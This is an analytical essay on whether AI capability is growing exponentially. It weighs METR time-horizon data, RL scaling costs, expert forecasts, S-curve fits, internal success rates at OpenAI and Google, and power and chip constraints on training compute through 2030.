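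These dates are already outdated because they extend the seven-month trend, and horizons have grown faster than that. The link between compute and capability matters more, and the recent acceleration at Anthropic casts some doubt on it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this acceleration. METR estimates a 1.9-fold speed-up, but it gets anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and 1.4 when it includes other companies' models.

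Training compute is also only one input. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic's results fit the case for a slowdown quite well, because the company's faster progress would have come from inputs that it can't expand at that pace indefinitely. If AI systems did most of the extra work, as METR tentatively concludes, the model leaves out something important, because it assumes that a shortage of compute prevents extra labour, whether human or AI, from speeding up research.

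### A speed-up that companies can't repeat

Progress sped up around 2024, when developers began to put serious effort into reinforcement learning (RL). Ord argues that RL uses compute very inefficiently and that companies could afford to scale it up only because they had been spending almost nothing on it.

Ord's main evidence in *How Well Does RL Scale?* is a pair of graphs that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. Giving the model roughly 100 times more compute to work through each problem raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Using roughly 100 times more compute for RL training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second line is half as steep on a logarithmic scale, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Ord concludes that 10,000 times more RL training helps about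 as much as 100 times more compute at run time. In a later OpenAI graph, a 10,000-fold increase in RL training raised the score from about 26% to 88%, which roughly fits his estimate.

Ord also estimates, more roughly, how much RL training it would take to match the step from one GPT generation to the next. Earlier research suggests that a model needs about 1,000 times more compute at run time to match the effect of 100 times more pre-training. Doubling the number of factors of ten again, from three to six, gives a million times more RL training. RL is inefficient partly because the model learns so little from each attempt. In pre-training, every token of text provides a correction, whereas in RL the model may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the final answer was right.

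At first, companies could still increase RL greatly without adding much to their total training compute. The table shows how much the total grows when a company increases RL tenfold from different starting points.

| RL compute relative to pre-training | Growth in total training compute |
|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 1.09-fold |
| From 10% to 100% | 1.8-fold |
| From equal to 10 times as much | 5.5-fold |
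| From 10 to 100 times as much | 9.2-fold |

A chart xAI showed at Grok 4's launch in July 2025 suggested that the company was already using as much compute for RL as for pre-training. Ord thought in October 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close behind. He estimated that the industry had increased RL compute about a million-fold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another million-fold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million. For Grok 4, that would mean replacing each of 200,000 GPUs with five data centres the size of the one that held them all, and using as much electricity as the world uses in five years.

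On this view, the faster growth since 2024 was a one-off gain. Suppose that time horizons double every 3.5 months for two years and then go back to doubling every seven. They would stay about 11 times longer than they would have been without the speed-up, but they would grow no faster than before 2024.

The benchmark data don't yet settle whether this is right. Epoch AI found that reasoning models jumped ahead of other models once and then improved two to three times as fast. A single jump would not have changed the rate of improvement. But if a company increased RL in several steps, the trend would also be steeper until the steps ended. Developers changed several other things in the same few months, including how long models reason, so the data can't isolate the effect of RL.

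In February 2026, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord said he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He thought companies could still increase RL about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and perhaps tenfold again after that, and he expected a lot of new computing capacity. METR's November 2026 result, that capability was still growing exponentially on tasks a program can check, therefore fits his forecast too. The next two years will be a much better test, though companies could still keep METR's curve rising by spending more on each attempt, because the time horizon isn't adjusted for cost.

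### The cost of longer reasoning

If RL becomes too expensive to expand, companies can still let models reason for longer. Ord found that most of the improvement in the first reasoning models came from longer reasoning. RL added perhaps 1% to the cost of training, but it trained the models to use chains of reasoning about 30 times longer effectively. Unlike training, long reasoning increases the cost of every request. Ord also says that extra time helps a model solve a problem without making it more intelligent.

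Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that this cost doesn't last, because the price of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, at about a third of the cost. At the 10-fold rate, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI system first manages it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI warns that the trend may look better on benchmarks than in practice, because the small models that make it possible tend to be more brittle.

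Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen very quickly, but that much of the progress in top scores was possible only with more expensive models. Falling prices make last year's best performance affordable but help less with the cost of surpassing this year's, which is Ord's concern. Cheaper reasoning still lets a company do more of it on the same budget.

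Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 graphs, and Ord had only a few points to estimate the slopes from. In a separate study, one RL method improved scores more than twice as fast as another. Doubling the slope would reduce Ord's figure from 10,000-fold to 100-fold and eliminate RL's disadvantage relative to longer reasoning. That study used far less compute than o1 and o3, so it shows only that the slope depends heavily on the method.

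Longer tasks take more computation, just as they take a person more hours. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that people often mistake this for a rise in the cost of a given piece of work. A companion Redwood post estimates that current models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share hasn't risen as horizons have grown.

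At a constant hourly wage, a task that takes a person twice as long is worth roughly twice as much. AI work therefore stays worth paying for as long as its cost doesn't grow faster than the length of the task, and Redwood's figure suggests that it hasn't. Even if each success takes two attempts, the AI costs only about 6% as much as a person, provided that somebody can cheaply check which attempt succeeded.

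Companies can also run many copies of a model at once. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that this mostly increases speed. In the experiments he reviews, adding agents helped solve many problems faster, but the gains on harder problems shrank very quickly and sometimes nearly stopped. He acknowledges that the data are limited and that better ways of dividing problems could change the result.

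### Whether present methods can reach general intelligence

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former chief AI scientist at Meta, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argue that today's language models won't reach general intelligence however much compute companies give them. LeCun thinks that a system trained mainly to predict text doesn't learn enough about how the physical world works to plan in it. He favours systems that learn from video and other sensory data and make abstract predictions about what will happen. Marcus argues that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training data but are unreliable on unfamiliar ones. He wants developers to combine the networks with explicit rules and symbols.

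In talks in 2023, LeCun also argued that errors compound as answers get longer. If each token has a probability *e* of taking an answer off course for good, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With *e* at 1%, an answer has a 37% chance of being right at 100 tokens and about a one in 23,000 chance at 1,000. But this assumes that the model never recovers from a mistake, and reasoning models often notice their errors and fix them. Even on LeCun's assumptions, halving *e* roughly doubles the length of answer a model can produce with the same chance of success, so horizons would grow steadily if the error rate fell steadily.

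If Ord is right, the doubling time will lengthen once companies stop multiplying their inputs so quickly, but present methods could still eventually reach general intelligence. LeCun's position doesn't imply a precise prediction about METR's curve, because horizons on software tasks could keep doubling until 2030 while the same models failed at physical reasoning or at problems unlike any in their training data. A slowdown in 2027 would support Ord's argument but wouldn't show that LeCun was right, because the cause could be a shortage of money.

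Marcus holds both views to some extent, since he has also predicted diminishing returns from scaling. In 2022, he published the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". The longest measured time horizon has since grown from under four minutes to more than 12 hours. This growth counts against his timing, though less clearly against his claim about unfamiliar problems.

### Forecasts with later dates

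The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

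The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047. These dates assume that AGI arrives this century. Including the experts' 20% chance that it doesn't moves their median from 2050 to the late 2050s, by a rough calculation.

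Forecasters on the public prediction site Metaculus expect a general AI system much sooner, with a median of October 2032 as of July 2026. But they use a different definition, which requires a single system to pass a two-hour conversation test against expert judges, assemble a model car from instructions and do well on academic and programming tests. This includes some physical work but doesn't require the system to beat strong professionals in every office job.

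The Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts and superforecasters when an AI system would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. The best 80% horizon was about an hour and a half when the survey opened, so the experts' answer implies a doubling time of about two years, far longer than any in METR's data. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The experts had expected the best horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Even if the horizon doubled only every seven months from there, as in the old trend, it would reach eight hours in early 2027.

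The panel had made similar mistakes before. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. That score represents only five of the 15 problems, but experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY.

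Because these errors are all in the same direction, the panel's forecasts are weak evidence that progress on benchmarks is about to slow. The errors are less informative about whether the panel's AGI dates are too late. Its definition of AGI requires a system to outperform good professionals in every non-physical occupation, so a system that did the work of every programmer could still fall short.

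## Whether the rising curves measure general capability

Forecasters who underestimate benchmark scores can still be right about AGI only if benchmarks measure something narrower than general capability. Critics of the exponential forecast mostly accept METR's and Epoch AI's published measurements, but they object to the choice of scale and the kind of task, and they doubt that models improve as quickly at ordinary work.

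### A straight line on one scale, an exponential on another

The best ECI score has risen in nearly a straight line since late 2024, while the time horizon has multiplied, even though both scales describe largely the same models. Naam estimates in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the 80% horizon doubles with about every five ECI points, so a gain of 14 points a year means the horizon grows about sevenfold a year.

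The two scales fit together because both come from item-response theory, a method that exam designers use to estimate the ability of each candidate and the difficulty of each question at the same time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write a simple version of METR's success curve in this form:

log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *α* − *β* log₂(*t*)

where *P* and *t* are again the chance of success and the human time, *α* is the model's ability and *β* sets how quickly tasks get harder as they get longer. The chance is 50% when the right-hand side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2 to the power *α*/*β*. If ability rises by the same amount every year, the horizon grows exponentially. Epoch AI plots ability itself, without converting it into human time, so the same progress appears as a straight line.

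"AI capability is growing exponentially" therefore combines two claims. One is that the pace has been steady, which both scales support. The other is that hours of human work are the right unit. No data about AI models can establish that, because an analyst can turn any steadily rising series into a straight line, an exponential or a flattening curve by changing the scale of the vertical axis. For example, a steady rise in earthquake magnitude is an exponential rise in ground motion, because each extra point of magnitude means ten times as much motion.

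Hours are a practical measure of capability because employers pay for them, so a longer horizon gives some indication of which jobs a system might do. But a model that can handle tasks twice as long isn't twice as intelligent in any agreed sense. The date on which a model first does a given job doesn't depend on the scale used to measure capability, so a forecast of that date is easier to check than a claim about the shape of a curve.

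The growth may not even be steady. Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that the index bends upwards when Anthropic's unreleased models are added.

### Fitting an S-curve to METR's data

The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so analysts can only look for signs that growth has already begun to slow. The usual sign is the inflection point, where an S-curve is halfway to its ceiling and stops getting steeper. METR fitted an S-curve in its 2025 paper and found an inflection point far in the future.

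*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) proposes an S-curve as "a competing hypothesis" to METR's exponential. The paper fits the curve to METR's horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and estimates that the inflection point was 6 June 2025. The S-curve's typical error is 5 minutes, compared with 18 for the exponential.

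The comparison isn't fair, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the curve with the smallest squared error in minutes, whereas METR minimises the error in the logarithm of the horizon. Squaring errors in minutes gives the latest models nearly all the weight. A 10% error on a horizon of 150 minutes adds 225 to the total, while predicting eight minutes instead of four for GPT-4 adds only 16. The S-curve therefore mostly describes progress since late 2024, a period in which horizons measured in minutes rose in nearly a straight line.

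Later models soon exceeded this curve's ceiling. GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed halfway point with a horizon of a little over two hours, so the ceiling could be at most about twice that, or four and a half hours. METR revised its GPT-5 estimate upward, but that would raise the ceiling to only about seven hours. Claude Opus 4.6 probably passed seven hours in the month the preprint appeared, and by May Claude Mythos Preview had reached more than twice that ceiling.

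Ge and colleagues also proposed a more interesting model, in which the horizon depends on two technologies:

horizon = *γ*₁ × base × (1 + *γ*₂ × reasoning)

"Base" capability is what a model can do without explicit reasoning. In their fit, base and reasoning capability each follow a separate S-curve. Base capability passed its inflection point in November 2024, just after the first reasoning model came out, and reasoning was projected to pass its own on 6 June 2026. The projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

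The idea behind it is that successive S-curves can together look like an exponential. Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about a simplified case, in which several technologies multiply each other's effects and mature one after another at equal intervals. Capability grows exponentially at first, its growth rate falls each time a technology matures, and it levels off after the last one does. Growth stays exponential only if developers keep finding new technologies at least as fast as the old ones mature.

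METR's November result, that horizons on checkable tasks are still growing exponentially, counts against the projected plateau, but it isn't decisive because the two forecasts had only begun to diverge a few months earlier. The hypothesis is also hard to refute, since its supporters could attribute any further growth to a new breakthrough unless they say in advance what counts as one. Ge and colleagues consider continued exponential growth plausible and leave judging the chance of another breakthrough to people who know the technology.

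### Why equal multiples are not equal steps

In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption in October 2026 with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced log₂(*t*) in the formula with a flexible curve, shared by all systems, that could rise at different rates for tasks of different lengths.

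The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a task that takes a person 30 minutes is barely harder for AI than one that takes 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

To check that the bend wasn't an artifact of the fit, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and repeatedly predicted the results in one group from the other four. Their version was more accurate than the straight-line version on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from six systems, mostly of the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For some of them, the corrected horizon lies outside METR's 95% confidence interval. For the strongest systems, the choice of curve makes almost no difference.

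The finding affects how to read METR's chart more than whether to believe its upward trend. Nguyen and Fithian say they don't dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted each system's estimated ability instead of its horizon, the rescaled estimates matched METR's line almost perfectly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore track ability on software tasks well but overstate how precisely anyone can convert that ability into hours.

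The conversion will matter more as tasks get longer. The suite that Nguyen and Fithian analysed stops at about 30 hours, and they see no reason why the relation should stay straight beyond that. If 400-hour tasks turned out to be barely harder for AI than 40-hour tasks, a small gain in ability would raise horizons tenfold, and forecasters might mistake this for a sudden jump in ability. If difficulty instead rose steeply with task length, horizons would barely grow even as ability improved, and progress would seem to have stalled. The tasks that METR added in November are much longer than the earlier ones, so either distortion could now appear.

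Length also leaves out much of what makes a task hard for a particular system. If length and overall ability alone determined the chance of success, a system's repeated attempts at a task would all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time. In METR's data, this happens 83% of the time. As GPT-5's results on two-hour tasks also show, a manager can't tell from a task's length whether an agent can do it reliably.

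Outside software, the time a task takes humans can be an even poorer guide to whether AI will succeed at it. METR found only a weak link between the two on tasks about understanding videos. Nguyen and Fithian cite a similar finding by Matthias Mertens and colleagues for a broad range of economically useful tasks. METR found exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. If the spread were three orders of magnitude, a system with a ten-hour horizon in one field could have a 36-second horizon in another. A single number can't describe such a system's general capability, even if all its horizons are doubling.

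### Test tasks, human baselines and ordinary work

In Transformer, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers, because the tasks are contrived and the human completion times come from a very small, biased sample of METR's peers.

METR had already conceded much of the first point. Its 2025 paper lists systematic differences between its test tasks and real ones. A program has to score every answer, which leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgments. The agent never has to cooperate or compete with other agents. Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource or punish a mistake severely. Most of these differences should make the tests easier than real work. Lee adds that real tasks often depend on other tasks, that their goals change along the way, and that people may disagree about whether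 the job was done well.

The second point also has some force. METR typically has about four attempts by professionals for each task, and for 29% of tasks it had no valid measurements and used an expert's estimate instead. But it isn't obvious which way the resulting error goes. People who would take longest on a hard task are also more likely to give up or fail, and METR counts only successful attempts, which makes the recorded times, and therefore the horizons, too short. METR's use of newcomers makes the horizons too long as a guide to replacing experienced staff.

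Bias in the human sample could badly skew estimates of how long a task AI can do today, but it would distort the doubling time only if it varied with the length of the task. Witkin's first point is a bigger threat to the forecast, because companies might be improving their models mainly at tasks that a program can score.

Agents have also done much more than METR's chart suggested they could. By February 2026, as Cotra noted, they had written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take one person weeks or months. The results had flaws but were better than most people expected. These projects had unusually clear specifications, and existing tests could show whether the program worked. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the same pattern inside AI companies, where agents complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress is easy to verify,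 but do significantly worse when they need strategic judgment or have to anticipate an adversary.

So METR's horizon is too low for long projects with a clear specification and too high for much shorter work without one. How quickly AI spreads through an office will depend on the models and on how much of the work people can easily specify and check.

### METR's judgment tasks

In November, the tasks that Kinniment and colleagues at METR gave AI models included some that no program can score. Newsroom America describes two of them. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR researchers, who develop such evaluations themselves, scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

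Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check an answer immediately, which is why it has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics. It is harder to use for work such as choosing a research direction, where nobody can define success precisely and it may take months to learn whether the choice was right. If companies can fix only the weaknesses they can score through training, the METR curve could keep rising while models' judgment improves slowly.

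The first result is good evidence of a weakness but poor evidence of how fast models are improving, because when every design fails, a model that is nearly good enough gets the same mark as a hopeless one. Early models would also have shown no progress on a test made up only of eight-hour programming tasks, even while they were improving quickly on shorter ones. The second task tracks progress better because models can approach the human score gradually. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has criticised claims of rapid AI transformation, welcomed the new tasks and wasn't surprised by the results.

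Some OpenAI researchers have noticed a similar weakness in their daily work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026). They said that agents lack "research taste" and produce sloppy work that people have to review closely. But one of their colleagues had no confidence that people would stay better at generating ideas for long.

### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

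Data from AI companies can test the curves on work that people actually needed done. OpenAI's agents at least doubled their success rates on research tasks between March and October 2026, reaching 46% on tasks of two to four hours, but success varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of requests to monitor a training run but only 35% of requests to launch one. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* uses broader categories and reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

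OpenAI doesn't time people on these tasks. In its first report, in September, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify its researchers' sessions by outcome and by the estimated time a human would need. It left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, which probably removed many of the messiest ones. It found that a human had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The November report uses an updated method and gives success rates for agents working on their own.

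OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which could explain part of the improvement but probably not most of it. By a rough calculation, moving a tenth of all tasks from the worst category, code for serving models (25%), to monitoring (79%) would raise the average by about five points. Producing the whole 23-point rise on two-to-four-hour tasks would require moving more than 40% of the tasks this way. Researchers may also have moved toward harder tasks, since the September report found that they were delegating higher-level and longer work than before.

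Agents with a low success rate can still be useful, because a researcher can correct them halfway through or let them try again. In an OpenAI survey reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the latest internal model to working with both a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The survey measures help with work that people direct, which is easier than doing the work alone.

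Google published a similar chart when it announced its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam puts the 80% success point at tasks of around nine minutes. The chart covers only one period, so it doesn't measure growth.

### Naam's 33-fold and 41-fold gaps

Naam compares these company figures with horizons that he derives from benchmarks. For OpenAI, he puts the 80% horizon on real work at 16 minutes, while the benchmark-derived horizon is about nine hours, or 33 times as long. For Google, the company's chart shows nine minutes, while the benchmark-derived horizon is about six hours, or 41 times as long. He concludes that the famous charts may be right about benchmarks but are badly wrong about real work. *AI 2027* warned that there might be a large gap between benchmarks and practice, but its original scenario overshoots by a factor of more than 100.

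Naam gets the nine-hour and six-hour horizons by converting ECI scores, not from METR measurements. The conversion assumes that five ECI points still equal one doubling of the horizon for models beyond METR's measured range. The best 80% horizon that METR had measured by May was about three hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is about 12 times Naam's figure for OpenAI and 21 times his figure for Google. The comparison is rough because the companies' models were newer, but it suggests that a good part of the gap depends on the conversion.

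The two sets of human times may also assume different levels of expertise. METR times newcomers, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's times describe its own researchers, dividing Naam's multiples by ten leaves gaps of about 3.3 and 4.1, a lag of seven or eight months at a doubling every four months. But OpenAI describes its figure only as the estimated time a human would take. If its classifier estimated times for newcomers, the correction doesn't apply, and most of the gap remains.

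Naam makes one adjustment in the companies' favour, raising OpenAI's horizon to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for failures in the agents' tools. He says the uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions much, but an 80% horizon is very sensitive to impossible requests. Suppose an agent's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon, as with *k* = 1 in METR's curve. If 15% of requests are impossible for anyone, the agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. It can do that only on tasks at most a sixteenth as long as its 50% horizon, so its measured 80% horizon falls by a factor of four without any change in ability. If more than 20% of requests are impossible, it has no 80% horizon.

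A constant gap would delay the effects of AI without changing the doubling time. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months. Naam accepts this arithmetic but makes the stronger claim that the gap is growing. His evidence is that OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

Whether OpenAI's data support him depends on the success rate. Extending the curve fitted to OpenAI's four published rates to 80% success, with each range of task lengths represented by its geometric midpoint, gives these horizons:

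| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% estimates are especially crude because that horizon is far below the two-hour minimum of the tasks used. Still, the same data show the 50% horizon growing at close to METR's pace and the 80% horizon growing much more slowly. The curve became flatter between March and October because agents improved more on long tasks, and less on short ones, than the usual pattern would imply. This is possibly because the remaining failures depend less on length and more on the kind of work or on unclear instructions. If so, agents would keep taking on longer jobs, but people would still have to check even short ones.

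Naam is right that a benchmark horizon doesn't show how long a job an employer can safely hand over to AI. His evidence that progress on real work is falling behind is weaker, because it depends on the 80% threshold, a few months of data from one company, and tasks chosen by the company's researchers.

### Evidence that would settle the question

A fixed set of real requests would remove most of these uncertainties. A company could save several hundred requests from one month, including the unclear ones, and give them to every new model. Changes in what researchers delegate would then no longer affect the trend. The company could also time both newcomers and its own staff on a sample of the tasks, which would replace the tenfold guess with a measurement and make METR's hours comparable with OpenAI's.

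OpenAI considers the amount of code its researchers produce easy to count but hard to interpret, because nobody knows how closely it follows research progress. As agents take over some tasks, the tasks they can't do take up more of people's time and limit the pace of the whole project. More code therefore wouldn't settle whether general capability is growing. A convincing measure would be the number of finished results that people outside the team use.

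OpenAI's existing series can also provide a test during 2027. If its 50% horizon keeps doubling every five months and the curve keeps its October shape, agents will succeed on about 57% of tasks of four to eight hours by August, up from 35%. If the success rate is still near 40% by then while METR's horizon on checkable tasks has quadrupled, Naam's case will be much stronger. For judgment, the most informative result would be a graded score on tasks like METR's, repeated with each new model. Repeated scores would show whether the weakness is shrinking at a steady rate, which would delay general AI, or persisting, which could prevent present methods from reaching it.

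## Whether compute, power and money can keep growing

Much of AI's progress, however it is measured, has come from companies using more computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four- to sixfold. The largest training run it knows of produced xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 and took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. No public estimates exist for the closed frontier models of 2026, so outsiders can't tell whether the fivefold pace has continued this year.

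Five more years of fivefold annual growth would multiply compute by 5⁵, or 3,125, and bring the largest run in 2030 to about 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the largest feasible run by 2030 would be 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about an eighth as much. Growth of about 3.3-fold a year would reach that figure, and fourfold growth would overshoot it by a factor of 2.5. So either Epoch AI's estimate was too low, or growth has to slow before 2030.

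### Chips, speed and the length of a run

A training run uses more compute when the developer adds chips, buys faster ones or runs them longer. Epoch AI measured how quickly each factor has grown among the largest models since 2018.

| Factor | Growth per year | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69-fold | about 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53-fold | about 33% |
| Faster chips, including lower precision | 1.41-fold | about 27% |

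Multiplying the three rates gives about 3.6-fold growth a year, while the direct estimate for these models is 4.2-fold. The two figures differ because many models lack data on at least one factor. Both are below the fivefold rate, which covers only language models and starts in 2020. Developers may also be using about 10% more of their chips' rated speed each year, but that estimate is based on only 22 models.

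Lower-precision arithmetic has no separate row because Epoch AI counts it under faster chips. A chip does more operations per second when each number takes up fewer bits. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Each switch to fewer bits gives a one-time gain. A doubling spread over six years adds only about 12% a year, and developers can't keep halving the number of bits for long.

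Longer training runs will probably be the first factor to stop contributing to compute growth. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B for 72 days, and OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 for about 100. If runs keep getting 1.53 times longer each year, a 100-day run would last a year in three years' time. Epoch AI considers runs of more than a year unlikely, because developers want to start again with the better algorithms that appear in the meantime. Without longer runs, compute can grow only through more chips and faster chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* puts the growth from these two sources at about 2.4-fold a year, close to the 2.3-fold growth of the world's stock of Nvidia chips. Developers could offset the loss by buying chips more quickly, but they couldn't outpace the world's supply of chips indefinitely.

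### What a training run in 2030 would need

Epoch AI's August 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated the largest training run that each of four possible limits would allow. The last column compares these estimates with the run that fivefold growth would produce.

| Limit | Supply in 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP | Room for 1.6 × 10³⁰? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | No |
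| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | Only near the top of the range |
| Chips | Equivalent of 20 to 400 million H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | Yes, in the upper part |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | Probably |
| Delays inside one run | Similar to 2024 hardware | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | Yes |

Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit on growth. Its calculation starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s. Including cooling, networking and other equipment, each chip needed up to 1,700 watts, or 27 megawatts for the whole run. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. But Epoch AI assumed that by 2030 chips would be four times as energy-efficient, 8-bit numbers would double that efficiency, and runs would last three times as long. Together these changes cut the power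 needed by a factor of 24, so the larger run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or about 6 gigawatts (GW).

On the same assumptions, a run of 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP would need about 47 GW. That is a tenth of the average power the United States generated in 2023, and about six times what Epoch AI thought the best-supplied US company could devote to one run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion. At that price, 6 GW would cost about $230 billion and 47 GW about $1.8 trillion.

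### Electricity and the wait for a connection

Since 2024, AI companies have added power much faster than in Epoch AI's central projection, in which the AI share of US data centre capacity grew by 47% a year. OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026. AI computing worldwide already draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

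Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is 3.3-fold growth a year, the same pace that would lead to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030.

The long wait for a grid connection makes it hard to keep expanding the power supply for AI. In 2024, two utilities challenged Amazon's plan to take 960 megawatts directly from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, because they thought Amazon was avoiding its share of the grid's costs. The most recent US power stations above 3 gigawatts took around five years to build. Epoch AI thought companies could add gas or solar power within three to five years of deciding to do so. A company that wants new plants for a training run in 2030 would therefore have to order them by 2027 at the latest.

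Some companies get around the queue by using sites that already have power. The cloud company Fluidstack, for example, is renting 1.43 GW for Anthropic from several developers across five sites. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains that these developers already had scarce assets such as large power connections and permits. This is faster than starting with undeveloped land, but it uses up the sites that are easiest to develop.

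Delays are already affecting plans. Microsoft cut its forecast of 2026 capital spending by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data-centre programme, is on course for more than 9 GW at its US sites by 2029, but only 0.3 GW was operating in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Electricity therefore looks less like a fixed limit than it did in 2024, but it still determines how soon companies can use the chips they buy.

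### Packaging and memory

Manufacturers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to an AI chip's processor and join the parts using a technique called advanced packaging. In 2025, packaging and HBM limited the production of AI chips, while the supply of processors was sufficient, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. HBM now makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024.

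Even so, chip production has grown quickly. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. The computing capacity of the chips they sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. In contrast, Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google, shipped twice as much computing capacity in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

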